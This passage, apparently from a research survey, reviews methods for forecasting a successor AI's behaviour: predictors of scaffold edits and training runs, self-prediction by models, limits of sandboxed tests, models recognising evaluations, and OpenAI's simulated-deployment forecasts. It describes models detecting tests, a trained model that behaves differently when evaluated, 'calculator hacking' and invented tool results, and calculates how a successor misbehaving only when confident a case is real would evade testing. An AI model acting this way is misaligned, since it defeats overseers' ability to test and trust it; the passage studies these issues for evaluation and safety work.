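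The evidence that the forecaster learns is somewhat better. In 19 of 28 comparisons on later changes, new forecasters had lower errors than the ones in use. If each comparison were an independent coin toss, a result at least this good would occur about 4% of the time, but comparisons from the same search are not fully independent.

The absolute accuracy is much less impressive. Xie and colleagues report it for only one group of changes, on which an update reduced the Brier loss from 0.6169 to 0.5951. This loss is the sum of the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened, counting the actual outcome as 1 and the other three as 0. A perfect forecast scores 0, putting 100% on a wrong outcome scores 2, and giving each outcome 25% scores 0.75. If half of the patches passed and half failed, always giving those two outcomes 50% each would score 0.5. The updated forecasts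 are therefore better than giving every outcome the same probability, but may be no better than always forecasting how often each outcome occurs.

The forecaster makes some use of the proposed change. On 15 changes from searches on paper review and robotics, its error was 16% lower when it could read the change than when it saw only the parent and the history. Some of what it learned also seems to apply to new subjects. Agents that grade mathematical proofs had a median accuracy on unseen tasks 4 points higher with a forecaster developed on paper review and robotics than with a fresh one.

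### Ranking edits with a simple formula

Xie and colleagues' system still tests every change. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) uses forecasts to avoid most tests. At each step, its system proposes eight scaffold edits and runs only the one with the highest predicted score.

The predictor is a formula with ten fitted numbers:

predicted score = b + w₀R + w₁e₁ + … + w₈e₈

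R is the parent's success rate on a set of test tasks. The e's describe the text of the edit. An embedding program, which gives similar texts similar numbers, turns the text into 1,536 numbers, and a random projection reduces these to eight. To fit b and the w's, the system first makes 96 edits and measures each resulting version four times on 16 tasks. The formula then stays fixed for the 24 steps of the search.

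On edits left out of the fitting, the rank correlation between predicted and measured scores was between 0.18 and 0.34, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. Even a predictor this weak can be useful. If the true scores of proposed edits have a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of eight edits is about 4.3 points above average. Choosing among the eight with a predictor whose correlation is 0.3 would yield an edit about 1.3 points above average, and this selection can be repeated at every step.

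Darzi and colleagues compared their predictor with a version that uses only the parent's success rate, and with the Huxley-Gödel Machine's way of choosing parents. Each method could run the same number of evaluations. The table shows the percentage of unseen tasks that the final agent solved, averaged over twelve runs. HumanEval+ is a set of short Python problems.

| Model and benchmark | Formula with edit text | Huxley-Gödel selection | Parent's rate only |
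|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, HumanEval+ | 87.0 | 85.1 | 84.2 |
| GPT-4o, Polyglot | 28.4 | 25.7 | 23.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, HumanEval+ | 86.6 | 86.5 | 85.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Polyglot | 65.2 | 64.0 | 60.4 |

The full formula did best in all four cases, but some of the margins are small. With GPT-4o on HumanEval+, the 95% interval for its lead is 0.65 to 5.01 points over the parent's rate alone and −0.87 to 4.70 over Huxley-Gödel selection. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same benchmark, even the lead over the parent's rate may be due to chance.

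The predictor also takes many evaluations to set up. Labelling the 96 edits used about two thirds of all evaluations on Polyglot, so the search itself could test only 24 new versions, while Huxley-Gödel selection tested 144. A longer search would spread the setup evaluations over more steps, provided the formula still worked for edits to scaffolds that had changed a lot since it was fitted.

### Forecasting training runs

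When a change alters a model's weights, a forecaster can base its prediction on the training data, the settings and the early part of the training run, since there is no readable edit to examine.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, tested 11 language models on 682 real training runs. Each model saw the first 20% of a run's curve, along with the settings, a description and parts of the code, and had to predict the rest. The measure of skill is

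S = 1 − (error of the forecast / error of repeating the last value seen)

with the ratios averaged geometrically over runs. A skill of 0.7 means that the forecast's error is typically 30% of what one would get by assuming that the curve stays flat.

Claude Opus 5 reached a skill of 0.70 on the loss curves of pretraining runs, which show how a new model's prediction errors fall. The best curve-fitting program, which had no information about the experiment, reached 0.66. The difference was larger for reinforcement learning, where a model trains on rewards and the curves are noisy. Claude Opus 5 reached 0.43 there, and the best curve-fitting program reached 0.13. Claude Opus 5's skill fell to 0.31 on runs uploaded by members of the public, which often had few measurements.

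Failures were especially hard to predict. Among monitors that gave a false alarm on at most one in five healthy runs, a simple classifier based on curve statistics caught 41% of failing runs in advance, and the language models caught 36%. Only a monitor that tracked the quantity used to define many of the failures caught more than half.

Zhao and colleagues also trained 72 small models to test whether forecasters could predict the effect of a code change before it showed in the loss curve. The forecasters saw the first 20% of training, and the change froze part of the model after that point. Given a description of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 correctly predicted which run would end with the lower loss in all 36 pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted that the change would raise the loss by 0.098, and the actual increase was 0.116. However, all 36 pairs tested the same change, with different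 settings and random seeds. The result is strong evidence that both forecasters understood this change, but weak evidence of how often they would be right about a new one.

More information did not always improve the forecasts. The description and code raised Claude Opus 5's skill on reward curves from 0.33 to 0.43 but reduced its skill on fine-tuning runs by 0.19. On curves that track the best score an AI research agent has reached so far, adding the task description and settings increased GPT-5.6 Sol's error by 27%. The settings of a run on an unrelated task worked just as well as the correct ones. These curves have long flat stretches, and the models tended to predict gains that never came. For a single research agent, no forecaster did better than repeating the last value.

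Records of similar runs were more useful. When GPT-5.6 Sol was also given the complete curves of the three most similar runs in a database, its error in predicting loss curves fell by 39% when the database held 1,726 runs, but by only about 10% when it held 17. As with Hibbard's agent, the forecast depends on a similar change having been made before.

*TuneAhead*, by Luo, Long and colleagues (2026), predicts the final test score of a fine-tuning run after 100 training steps. It uses 14 measurements of the data, such as the share of near-duplicates, and 10 of the 100-step trial, such as how steadily the loss falls. A program made of many small decision trees learns from earlier runs how these measurements relate to the final score.

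Luo and colleagues carried out over 1,300 full fine-tuning runs of one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and kept 370 of them for testing. TuneAhead forecast each run's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Its root-mean-square error was 1.47 percentage points, and 95.1% of its forecasts were within 3 points of the actual score. With only the data measurements or only the trial measurements, the error was about 3.5 points. A team that wanted a score of at least 55% and followed the forecasts would complete 36% of the runs, keep 94.5% of the successful ones and save 58% of the computing time.

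The forecasts can also help repair a run. TuneAhead predicted 21.2% for one that scored 20.2%, and traced the low score to unstable training and many duplicates and outliers in the data. After Luo and colleagues lowered the learning rate, adjusted the optimizer and cleaned the data, the score rose to 48.7%.

This accuracy requires hundreds of completed runs on the same base model. Luo and colleagues had to train a new predictor for each model. With 400 runs of Llama-3-8B, the error was 5.02 points. A system that changes its own weights also changes the base model for the next round, so a predictor trained on earlier rounds may gradually become less accurate.

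### Predicting an unintended behaviour

An accurate forecast of a benchmark score may still miss a change in a particular behaviour. For example, a fine-tuned model might score 60% on an exam, as predicted, but also have become more willing to help with a crime.

Harmless-looking training data can change a model's behaviour. For instance, a model trained on texts that never mention pandas may start naming the panda as its favourite animal more often if the texts come from a source with that preference. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to predict this change without training the model. They ran the model on the texts and averaged its activations, the internal numbers it computes while reading. They then added a multiple of this average to the model's activations while it answered test questions, and counted how often it named the panda.

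For Qwen2.5-32B, the method predicted that the trained model would name the panda 23.2% of the time, and the actual figure was 63.4%. The results for Qwen3-14B, in percent, were:

| Answer | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| The UK | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

The method predicted the direction of the change correctly in three of the four cases and its size roughly correctly in two. It badly underestimated the change for Reagan and predicted an increase for New York, but the New York share fell almost to zero. Training on ordinary texts also reduced the New York answers, to 0.8%, which suggests that the training process had an effect that the average activations did not capture.

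Adding a larger multiple of the average does not solve the problem with Reagan. In one series of trials, the predicted share was 18.8% when Wang and colleagues added the average once and 21.4% when they added it twice. It fell to 3.2% when they added it three times, because the model began to produce nonsense. The method therefore could not reach 98.4%. Wang and colleagues also tried a range of multiples and reported the best result. If "best" means closest to the trained model, nobody could choose that multiple before training.

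Still, the forecast for Qwen3-14B took about 450 seconds of computing time, compared with 2,519 for training on the panda data. Neither a keyword search of the texts nor GPT-4o, when asked to look for hidden bias, detected the problem. The method could give a quick warning that a dataset needs a closer look, but a low prediction is not a good reason to skip testing the trained model.

### Whether a model knows itself better than others do

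A simpler method would be to ask the model how it will behave. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested this on nine evaluations with nine models, three of them run both with and without extended reasoning. One evaluation measured, for each exam subject, how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user disagrees. Each model predicted these rates, and the researchers correlated its predictions with the measured rates across subjects.

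| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, with a record of its own past behaviour | 0.19 |
| Another model, with the same record | 0.28 |
| The model, with the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, with the same questions, about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The average of other models' predictions about themselves | 0.35 |
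| The average of other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The models' predictions had a correlation of 0.27 with their own behaviour and 0.25 with that of other models. The gap should be much larger if models had special knowledge of themselves. The most advanced models were not detectably better at predicting themselves than smaller ones. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the models mostly describe how AI assistants behave in general.

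On evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models did answer differently about themselves, predicting rates 15 percentage points lower on average than for AI agents in general. So a model's assurance that it would not do something harmful is weak evidence, and asking about AI agents in general may give a less biased answer.

The study does not show that models lack all self-knowledge. On some evaluations, nearly all models behave alike, so there is little for a model to know that is specific to itself. When given the exact questions, a model's predictions also added a little information beyond what could be learned from other models' behaviour. A self-modifying system faces a harder task than these tests because it has to predict the behaviour of a version that does not exist yet.

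Training can improve a model's predictions of its own behaviour, but it also changes that behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar measured how much more often each of four models endorsed a behaviour when "yes" was the endorsing answer than when "no" was. They then trained each model on its own answer rates and measured its behaviour again. All four models had become better at predicting this difference, but the difference itself had shifted, by 0.27 on average in Llama-3.3-70B and by 0.04 in DeepSeek V4 Flash.

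In Blandfort and Pawar's table, Qwen2.5-72B's predictions after training had a correlation of 0.95 with its old behaviour and 0.85 with its new behaviour, so they partly described the model as it was before training. Llama's predictions showed the reverse, with correlations of 0.74 for the old behaviour and 0.93 for the new, although Blandfort and Pawar name Llama as the model whose predictions describe its old behaviour. In either case, checking the predictions against the training records alone gives the wrong accuracy.

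Accurate self-prediction therefore requires a fixed point, a model whose behaviour after training matches what it was trained to predict. Suppose a model agrees with 40% of certain statements, and training it to predict 40% raises the actual rate to 50%. Training the original model to predict 50% instead might give a rate of 55%, and training it to predict 55% might give 57.5%. With more rounds, the rate approaches 60%, where prediction and behaviour agree. But if training the model to predict 40% gave a rate of 60%, and training it to predict 60% gave 40%, the rate would alternate between the two and never settle, much as no forecast is right about program C. Blandfort and Pawar ran one round.

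The skill also stayed narrow. Training Llama to predict features of its next answer, such as its second word, raised its accuracy on new questions from 45.8% to 73.6%. But its ability to predict its general tendencies from a description hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.18 before training and 0.19 after.

### Effects outside the test

Forecasters that learn from test results also learn the test's mistakes. For example, a forecaster trained on the Darwin Gödel Machine's results might correctly predict a high score for an edit that removes the markers used to detect false claims, even though removing them doesn't prevent false claims.

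An accurate forecast of a score also does not predict what will happen once people use the system. Luo and colleagues warn that TuneAhead does not assess safety or effects on society and should not be used as a safety filter. Xie and colleagues likewise limit their conclusions to benchmarks and simulated robots. The parcel firm might predict to within a percentage point what share of last year's orders the new routine would have delivered on time, and still not know whether customers will accept the new delivery hours.

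Hibbard's agent learns from the utility it actually received, which includes the effects of traffic and customers, so it does not have this gap. But it can learn about a kind of harm only after that harm occurs, and a harm that destroys the agent will never appear in its record.

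## How a sandboxed test can mislead

In a sandbox, a successor can make a harmful choice without harming anyone. If the parcel firm tests the new routing routine on last year's holiday orders and it returns the disastrous route, no van drives that route, and the firm can delete the routine and keep the old one. The firm learns what the routine does with those orders without needing a proof or forecast, and the routine will do the same in deployment wherever the input is the same.

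Few methods find common faults with less effort than a sandboxed test. As the trial on 30 holiday lists showed, a few runs can expose a high failure rate, and the testers need not know in advance what sort of fault to look for. But the sandbox must be properly isolated. In 2026, badly isolated tests of AI agents affected outside organisations.

Even a well-isolated test can mislead in four ways. The deployed successor may receive inputs that nobody tried, the world may react to it differently than the sandbox did, a fault may take weeks to appear, and the successor may detect that it is being tested.

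### Inputs that nobody tried

Suppose a successor completes n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when

p ≈ 3/n

so testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 clean trials, the rate may still be 0.1%, and a system that people use a million times a day would then fail 1,000 times a day.

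Drug researchers use the rule for side effects that did not occur in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. The rule gives an upper limit, and the true rate may be much lower or even zero. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked for side effects. Thoroughness matters in software tests too. If the parcel firm's scoring program checks only the length of each route, it will count a short route through a parade as a success.

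The trials must also resemble real use. In 3,000 randomly chosen days, about 150 are holidays, so a trial without failures limits the failure rate on holidays only to about 2%. If the testers chose only ordinary days, the trial sets no limit for holidays. An engineer who knows that a bridge can carry 40 tonnes can assume that it will carry 30, but software allows few inferences of this kind. For example, a routine that handles 300 orders and 400 orders may fail on 301. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that programs fail on specific, non-obvious combinations of events, not under some measurable excess of stress.

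This kind of testing would take too long to confirm very low failure rates. In 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight-control system that may fail with a probability of at most one in a billion on a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this target fails about once in 10 billion hours, so engineers running one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see a failure, and with 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years. Such a strict target is reasonable because, as Littlewood and Strigini calculate, even one failure per billion hours would mean a 10% chance of at least one failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

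Repairing each fault as it appears does not shorten the wait enough. Butler and Finelli use data from an experiment in which programmers removed bugs from a program one by one. The program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

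Another idea is to run three versions and let them vote. If each fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two will fail together in only about 3 runs in a trillion. But in an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 separately written versions of a program failed on the same inputs much more often than independence would predict. Successors descended from the same code would probably share even more of their faults.

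Littlewood and Strigini also ask how much confidence a perfect record justifies. For an observer who has no other information about a program and assumes a constant failure rate, the answer is

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

where t₀ is the number of hours the program has already run without failing. After 1,000 clean hours, it has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 and a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000.

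Earlier successes can add only a little confidence. If n earlier versions all met the required standard, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or about 91% after nine successes. The formula applies only if the new version is of the same kind as the old ones.

Littlewood and Strigini note that even a repair can introduce a new fault of any severity, so testers have to run the repaired program for a long time before they can trust it. But a system that rewrites itself every week never has more than 168 hours of direct evidence about its present code. Repeated repairs also don't always make software steadily more reliable. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. After a long series of repairs, the next repair was as likely to make the software less reliable as more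 reliable.

Testing works much better for modest reliability targets. In 1993, British nuclear industry guidelines did not allow anyone to assume that safety software failed less than once in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 trials without a failure support that figure with 95% confidence, and they take less than nine hours at one trial a second. One of Littlewood and Strigini's suggestions is to design the rest of the system so that the software doesn't need to be more reliable than this. The short final check for closed streets serves this purpose in the parcel firm's case.

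### A world that reacts

Suppose the new routine finds an empty side street that saves each van ten minutes. The sandbox uses last year's traffic data and confirms the saving. In deployment, 40 vans take that street every morning, two rival firms install the same routine, and the street fills up. Last year's data could not show this, because nobody was sending vans that way.

A sandbox built from past data records how the world reacted to the old decision procedure. It is therefore least reliable where the new procedure acts most differently, which is often where its designers expect the improvement. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of an alarm in a dangerous plant, whose effect on safety depends on how often it misses a danger or gives a false alarm, and on the operators' training. The effect of a new alarm is easy to assess only if it behaves almost exactly like the old one.

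With language models, the difficulty can arise after a single reply. Testers can start from a real conversation, as OpenAI does in its deployment simulations. But if the new model answers differently from the old one, the user's recorded response may no longer fit. To continue the conversation, the testers need a substitute for the user.

Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute used another language model as the substitute in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026). Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the user's messages and invented the results when the tested model tried to read a file or run a command. They started from Petri, an open-source testing program, but found that its simulations often had suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake results, so they copied the tools and working pattern of Claude Code, a real coding assistant. When Sonnet 4.5 compared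 transcripts from the two set-ups, it judged the new ones less test-like 74% of the time.

This measures how real the simulation looks, not how accurately it predicts people's reactions. A simulated customer can write a convincing complaint and still be far more patient than the firm's real ones. The firm could instead try the routine on a few real customers, but that is already a small deployment, and a trial with five vans on a side street would not show what 40 would do.

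### Faults that take weeks to appear

Suppose the new routine stores every street closure reported to it and never deletes one. After six weeks, its list is full and it ignores new closures. The firm could run 3,000 one-day tests at once without finding this fault, because each test starts with an empty list. To find it, the firm has to run a test for six weeks or simulate six weeks in less time.

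How much time testers can save depends partly on how often the program acts. Butler and Finelli estimate the average time before a test reveals a failure as

D ≈ R · K · t / P

where R is the time needed to test one input, K is the number of inputs per hour in normal use, t is the length of a mission in hours, and P is the permitted chance of failure per mission. With the aviation target and a tenth of a second per test, a system that receives ten inputs a second needs 1.14 million years. A system that receives one input a day needs only 1.3 years. Butler and Finelli warn that such figures are optimistic, because slower systems usually take longer over each input, and somebody has to check whether each output is right. If the routing routine needs a minute to plan a day's routes, the 1.3 years become almost 800.

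This formula also assumes that the chance of failure stays the same over time, which is not true of a list that slowly fills up. Butler and Finelli explain that testers then have to put the system into the state it would have reached at each stage and test it there. The parcel firm could start the test in week six with a nearly full list, but it would do this only if it already suspected the list. Testers may not think to set up the state that triggers an unforeseen fault.

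A sandboxed test can speed up code more easily than it can speed up people's reactions. A customer may put up with early-morning deliveries for two months before she switches to another firm. A simulation can cover those months in a minute if it replaces her with a formula for when customers leave, but the accuracy of the result then depends on the formula.

### Successors that can recognise a test

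More trials do not help if the successor can always tell a trial from real use and behaves differently in the trial. A sandbox rarely supplies the same input as the real world. The date may be a year old, or the customers may have invented names. Programmers sometimes make software respond to such signs on purpose, for example so that a test sends no messages to real drivers. A language model can learn to respond to such signs even if nobody programmed it to.

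Recognising a test, mentioning it and acting differently because of it are three separate things, and a model may do one without the others.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well language models recognize evaluations. Li and colleagues collected 746 transcripts of language models, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. Twelve models read the transcripts and answered questions such as whether the exchange served a real need or tested the model. For each model, Li and colleagues used a small part of the transcripts to choose, from 20 questions, up to five that best brought out its ability to recognize evaluations. A transcript's score was the share of answers that called it an evaluation.

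The main measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen evaluation gets a higher score than a randomly chosen transcript of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model tested did better than the company's older ones.

These figures depend on the method. Using the same questions for every model lowered some results by up to 0.08. The writing style of the model in the transcript also mattered. All the judges found real sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 the least test-like. The judges also often mistook real work for a test, answering "evaluation" about half the time in a side experiment with real coding sessions.

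Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on how well models recognise tests unprompted, since a model that cannot recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so without being asked. This assumes the models answered honestly, which nobody has tested.

Some models that appear to recognize tests are only recognizing a format. Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, tested 37 models with publicly available weights. On 500 chat transcripts, 24 of the models did better than chance, and the best reached an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for humans. Training to follow instructions improved recognition much more reliably than training to reason at length, and a tenfold increase in size added only about 0.07. They then used 5,733 prompts in which both tests and real requests could look like benchmark questions or casual messages. The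 best score fell to 0.622, and one model fell from 0.676 to 0.508, close to chance, apparently because it had learned what a benchmark question looks like.

Souly and colleagues distinguish clues in the simulated surroundings from clues in the task itself. They ran simulated sessions based on summaries of real coding tasks from their institute. When the models had to pick the simulated session out of a pair, most did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time. The models did much better when the simulated task came from tests for sabotage. In these tests, the model works as an assistant inside an AI company and helps to change or monitor an AI model, sometimes its own replacement. The models often pointed out how sensitive the situation was.

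More realistic simulated files and users cannot remove this kind of clue. Souly and colleagues argue that the clue is less of a problem if the same tasks also occur in deployment, because the model would be suspicious there too. But many of the most dangerous situations probably do not yet occur in real use, so a model that encounters one has good reason to suspect a test.

Models do not always mention their suspicions, so a low rate of mentions does not show that a model has failed to recognise a test. In the sabotage tests, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 12.7% of cases without extended reasoning and 17.1% with it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5% and 36.3%. Models often raised this possibility and then carried on as if the situation were real. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but Souly and colleagues could not read its reasoning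 and saw little other text from it.

A model can recognize a test without saying so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained to add type hints, short notes about what kind of data a variable holds, to its Python code in evaluations but not in deployment. The model sometimes added the hints without mentioning a test. It added fewer when researchers altered its internal activations to resemble those in deployment.

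Trainers taught that model its double behaviour. For ordinary models, the evidence that recognising a test changes behaviour is mixed. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that mentioned a test unprompted also refused more requests and got better safety scores. But an obviously suspicious request could cause both the remark and the refusal. Experiments that alter a model's activations avoid this problem. In a 2025 study, Sahar Abdelnabi and Ahmed Salem strengthened or weakened models' internal signs of test awareness. This changed how the models behaved on safety tests, but the size and direction of the change differed between models.

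Nayan and colleagues compared one small model's responses to 2,587 pairs of requests that differed only in whether the situation was described as real or hypothetical. Outright refusals fell from 16.5% in the real version to 10.7% in the hypothetical one. However, the model complied almost equally often in both cases, and ambiguous answers replaced most of the missing refusals.

Nayan and colleagues also gave 35 models 200 harmful requests with several different introductions. The models complied with an average of 18.0% of the requests without an introduction, 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the answer, and 12.2% when told that the situation was real. These averages do not support the paper's conclusion that benchmark scores overstate how safely models behave in use, because the models complied slightly less often when told that the situation was real than when told about a grader.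 Telling a model about a test is also different from the model noticing one itself.

Recognition, changes in behaviour and the effects of altering activations were only loosely related across the experiments. Only one of the 15 correlations between these measures was statistically significant. A model's recognition score therefore cannot replace directly measuring whether the model acts differently.

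Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models they tested, although Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help. They acknowledge that they might miss a model that sabotages work only when it is confident it won't be caught.

Such a model would be easier to catch if it sometimes failed to recognise a test. Suppose a successor misbehaves in 1% of real cases but never when it believes it is being tested, and it recognises 80% of tests. It then misbehaves in 0.2% of tests, and testers need about 1,500 trials for a 95% chance of seeing it misbehave, compared with 300 if it recognised no tests. If it recognises 99% of tests, they need about 30,000, and if it recognises all of them, no number is enough. The successor could lower its risk of discovery by misbehaving only when it is almost certain that a case is real, but it would then misbehave in fewer real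 cases too.

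## How well simulated deployment has forecast real behaviour

A test built from real conversations contains fewer signs that it is a simulation. OpenAI has begun to replay past conversations with new models before their release and to check the resulting forecasts against real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for models in the GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026. The people who chose these successor models needed the same kind of forecast as a system choosing its own successor.

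### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The method has five steps:

1. Strip identifying details from recent conversations with the old model and pick user messages at random. Keep each conversation up to the chosen message and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Have another language model, the grader, count the replies that show each listed kind of misbehaviour. Their share is the forecast.
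5. After release, use the same grader on real conversations with the new model.

The parcel firm could do something similar by running the new routine on each morning's real orders while the vans still follow the old routine's routes.

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to falsely claiming to have finished a task. They used about 1.3 million conversations, 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data. The study left out business accounts, outside programs that call the models, and conversations with attached files, so its results describe only part of the models' use.

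The team reconstructed the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after those models were released. For GPT-5.4, it registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

### How close the forecasts came

Williams and colleagues measure a forecast's error by dividing the larger of the forecast and actual rates by the smaller. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error factor of 1.5. If a behaviour occurs in 10 of 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7 per 100,000. The largest errors can be roughly ten times as big.

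The forecasts for GPT-5.4 include clear successes and clear failures. These rates are per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing a tool's results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
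| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Across the three releases, forecasts and outcomes had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This overstates how good the forecasts were, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others and stay that way from one model to the next. Calculated from the published rates, the correlation with GPT-5.4's outcomes is about 0.87 for both the simulated forecasts and GPT-5.2's old rates.

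Williams and colleagues tested the simulation against the assumption that nothing would change. They scored each forecast by

loss = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

where p is the forecast rate and K is the number of replies, out of N, that showed the behaviour. A lower loss is better. The simulation had the lower loss for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average loss was slightly higher. Its failure on fabricated facts cancelled its success on tool results, and the calculator behaviour accounts for most of the remaining difference. An earlier version of the analysis had put the simulation slightly ahead, because it contained a copying error that gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7.

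The simulation did better at predicting the direction of large changes. Williams and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real conversations that had led earlier models to misbehave. They did not compare its forecasts with those from hand-written tests, but they regard the challenging prompts as at least as hard to beat. Across the nine kinds of disallowed content that both methods cover, 13 rates rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 over three changes of model. The simulation got the direction right for 12 of them (92%) and the challenging prompts for seven (54%). Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of the large changes.

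Three of the six misses from the challenging prompts concern extremist content. No model failed those prompts, so they could not show a change. Without these three, the scores are 9 out of 10 and 7 out of 10.

The simulation also forecast the rates of six of the nine kinds of content better than the challenging prompts did. The difference is barely statistically significant, and Williams and colleagues do not treat it as confirmed because they had corrected a mistake in the rival forecasts after seeing the outcomes. The forecasts made before the release were not clearly more accurate than either alternative.

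Nobody knows before a release which rates will change a lot, so how often forecasts of large changes come true also matters. For eight behaviours, the forecast for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's actual rate by a factor of at least 1.5, and the actual rate moved in the forecast direction for five of them. It is safer to compare the new model's simulated rate with the old model's simulated rate than with its actual rate, because a bias that affects both simulations equally cancels out.

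### Where the errors came from

Williams and colleagues separated two sources of error by also replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4:

forecast / actual = (forecast from old conversations / forecast from new conversations) × (forecast from new conversations / actual)

The first ratio measures the effect of using conversations with the old model. The second measures flaws in the simulation itself, such as tools that respond differently than they do in ChatGPT. These two sources of error can partly cancel.

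Flaws in the simulation caused most of the largest errors. Without these flaws, the largest error factor for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main flaw was a mismatch between the software that produced the simulated replies and the software that runs ChatGPT. OpenAI has since fixed the mismatch, but only forecasts for later releases can show how much the fix helps.

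### The calculator case

GPT-5.1 had a new fault that Williams and colleagues call "calculator hacking". The model used its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web. The automatic search found this fault when the team had GPT-5.1 replay conversations that people had held with its predecessor, so such replays can reveal faults that are new to a model. However, the team already knew about the fault when it ran the search, and the fault was relatively common, so the case is little evidence of whether the search would find a rare one.

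The same fault produced the worst forecast for GPT-5.4. The simulation predicted a fall from 11.0 to 1.7 per 100,000 replies, but the real rate more than tripled. Williams and colleagues attribute this mainly to flaws in the simulation, which is plausible because the fault depends on a tool. They acknowledge that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

OpenAI does not expect simulated deployment to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. The search for unlisted kinds of misbehaviour can be expected to find only those that are more common than that. Williams and colleagues assume that it finds any kind that occurs at least ten times. A behaviour that occurs in 1 in 35,000 conversations would appear 20 times on average in 700,000 conversations, and almost certainly at least ten times. The search of real conversations with GPT-5.4 found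 nothing new, which is evidence against new misbehaviour above that rate if the assumption holds.

### Whether the model suspected a test

Williams and colleagues showed transcripts of GPT-5.2 at work to separate copies of the model and asked whether each transcript came from real use or a test. The copies recognised 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from conventional tests, often from obvious signs such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. They labelled 5.4% of the real conversations as tests and, according to OpenAI, 5.1% of the simulated ones.

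The researchers also searched the model's written reasoning. In tests designed to reveal scheming or cheating, the model explicitly reasoned that it was being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. It reasoned about oversight more generally in 62% to 76% of test cases, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. On all three measures, the rates in simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real ones.

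In this comparison, GPT-5.2 continued conversations in which it had also written the earlier replies. Before a release, the earlier replies come from another model, and the change of style might make the candidate model suspect a test. A model might also suspect a test without writing that down.

### Imitating an agent's tools

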